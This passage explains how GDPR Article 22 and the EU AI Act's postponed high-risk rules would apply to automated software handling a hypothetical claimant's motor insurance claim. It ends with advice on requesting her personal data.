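Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since May 2018. The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation adopted this year postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated on 21 October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

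One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for complying with the rules were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management. Providers that follow an official standard can presume they comply with the matching part of the Act, but most still have to prepare without that assurance.

In general, a system already on the market when the rules start has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, have to comply by August 2030 even if nothing changes. The European Commission draft still gives the original cut-off of 2 August 2026 in one passage but refers elsewhere to the date on which the high-risk rules apply. With either date, vendors have a reason to release products early and then describe every update as minor.

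### Keller's claim under both laws

In Munich, the AI Act would not class any of the software in Keller's motor claim as high-risk. Colossus, which uses fixed rules, might not even count as AI under the Act, whose definition requires a system that infers how to produce its outputs. Article 22 could still apply to all of it. The table compares her claim under that article with similar functions in a life insurance application, which is on the AI Act's list:

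| What the software does | Keller's claim under Article 22 | A life insurance application under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Labels a letter "medical report" | Not a decision | Exempt, if used separately |
| Copies a date into a field | Not a decision | Exempt, if used separately |
| Labels the file "complex" and moves it to a slower queue | Possibly a decision, if the delay affects her significantly | Probably high-risk, because the label evaluates the applicant |
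| Suggests a figure after the handler has recorded their own | Probably not an automated decision | High-risk |
| Suggests a figure that the handler approves in 40 seconds | Probably an automated decision | High-risk |

The last two rows show how the laws differ. Under Article 22, whether an office can lawfully use the software depends on what the handler does with it. Under the AI Act, the handler's care doesn't affect the product's class, because the provider has to classify the product before anyone uses it. Article 22 is better suited to cases where an insurer buys a sensible tool but gives its staff no time to read. The AI Act can prevent problems in the tool itself, such as poor testing, which no individual claimant could discover.

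A single wrong field can change the result, even though the extractor looks harmless in both columns. If the software copies the wrong date of loss and a rule then rejects the claim as too late, the rejection is an automated decision even though the extraction was not. If no rule acts on the field, Keller has to rely on the handler to notice the mistake, or on her other rights under the GDPR.

Article 22 is hard for claimants to use because they rarely know when it applies. An insurer has to tell people about solely automated decisions, but an insurer that believes its handlers make every decision will think it has nothing to disclose. Keller would have to suspect that nobody had read her file, and the evidence for that is in the insurer's log.

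Before she signs the release, she should use a simpler right and ask the insurer for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. Anyone can ask this of an organisation, and the copy usually has to arrive within a month. It should include the extracted fields and any score attached to her claim, though the insurer may try to withhold some of it. If the copy lists her mother's neck surgery as her own, she can have it corrected.
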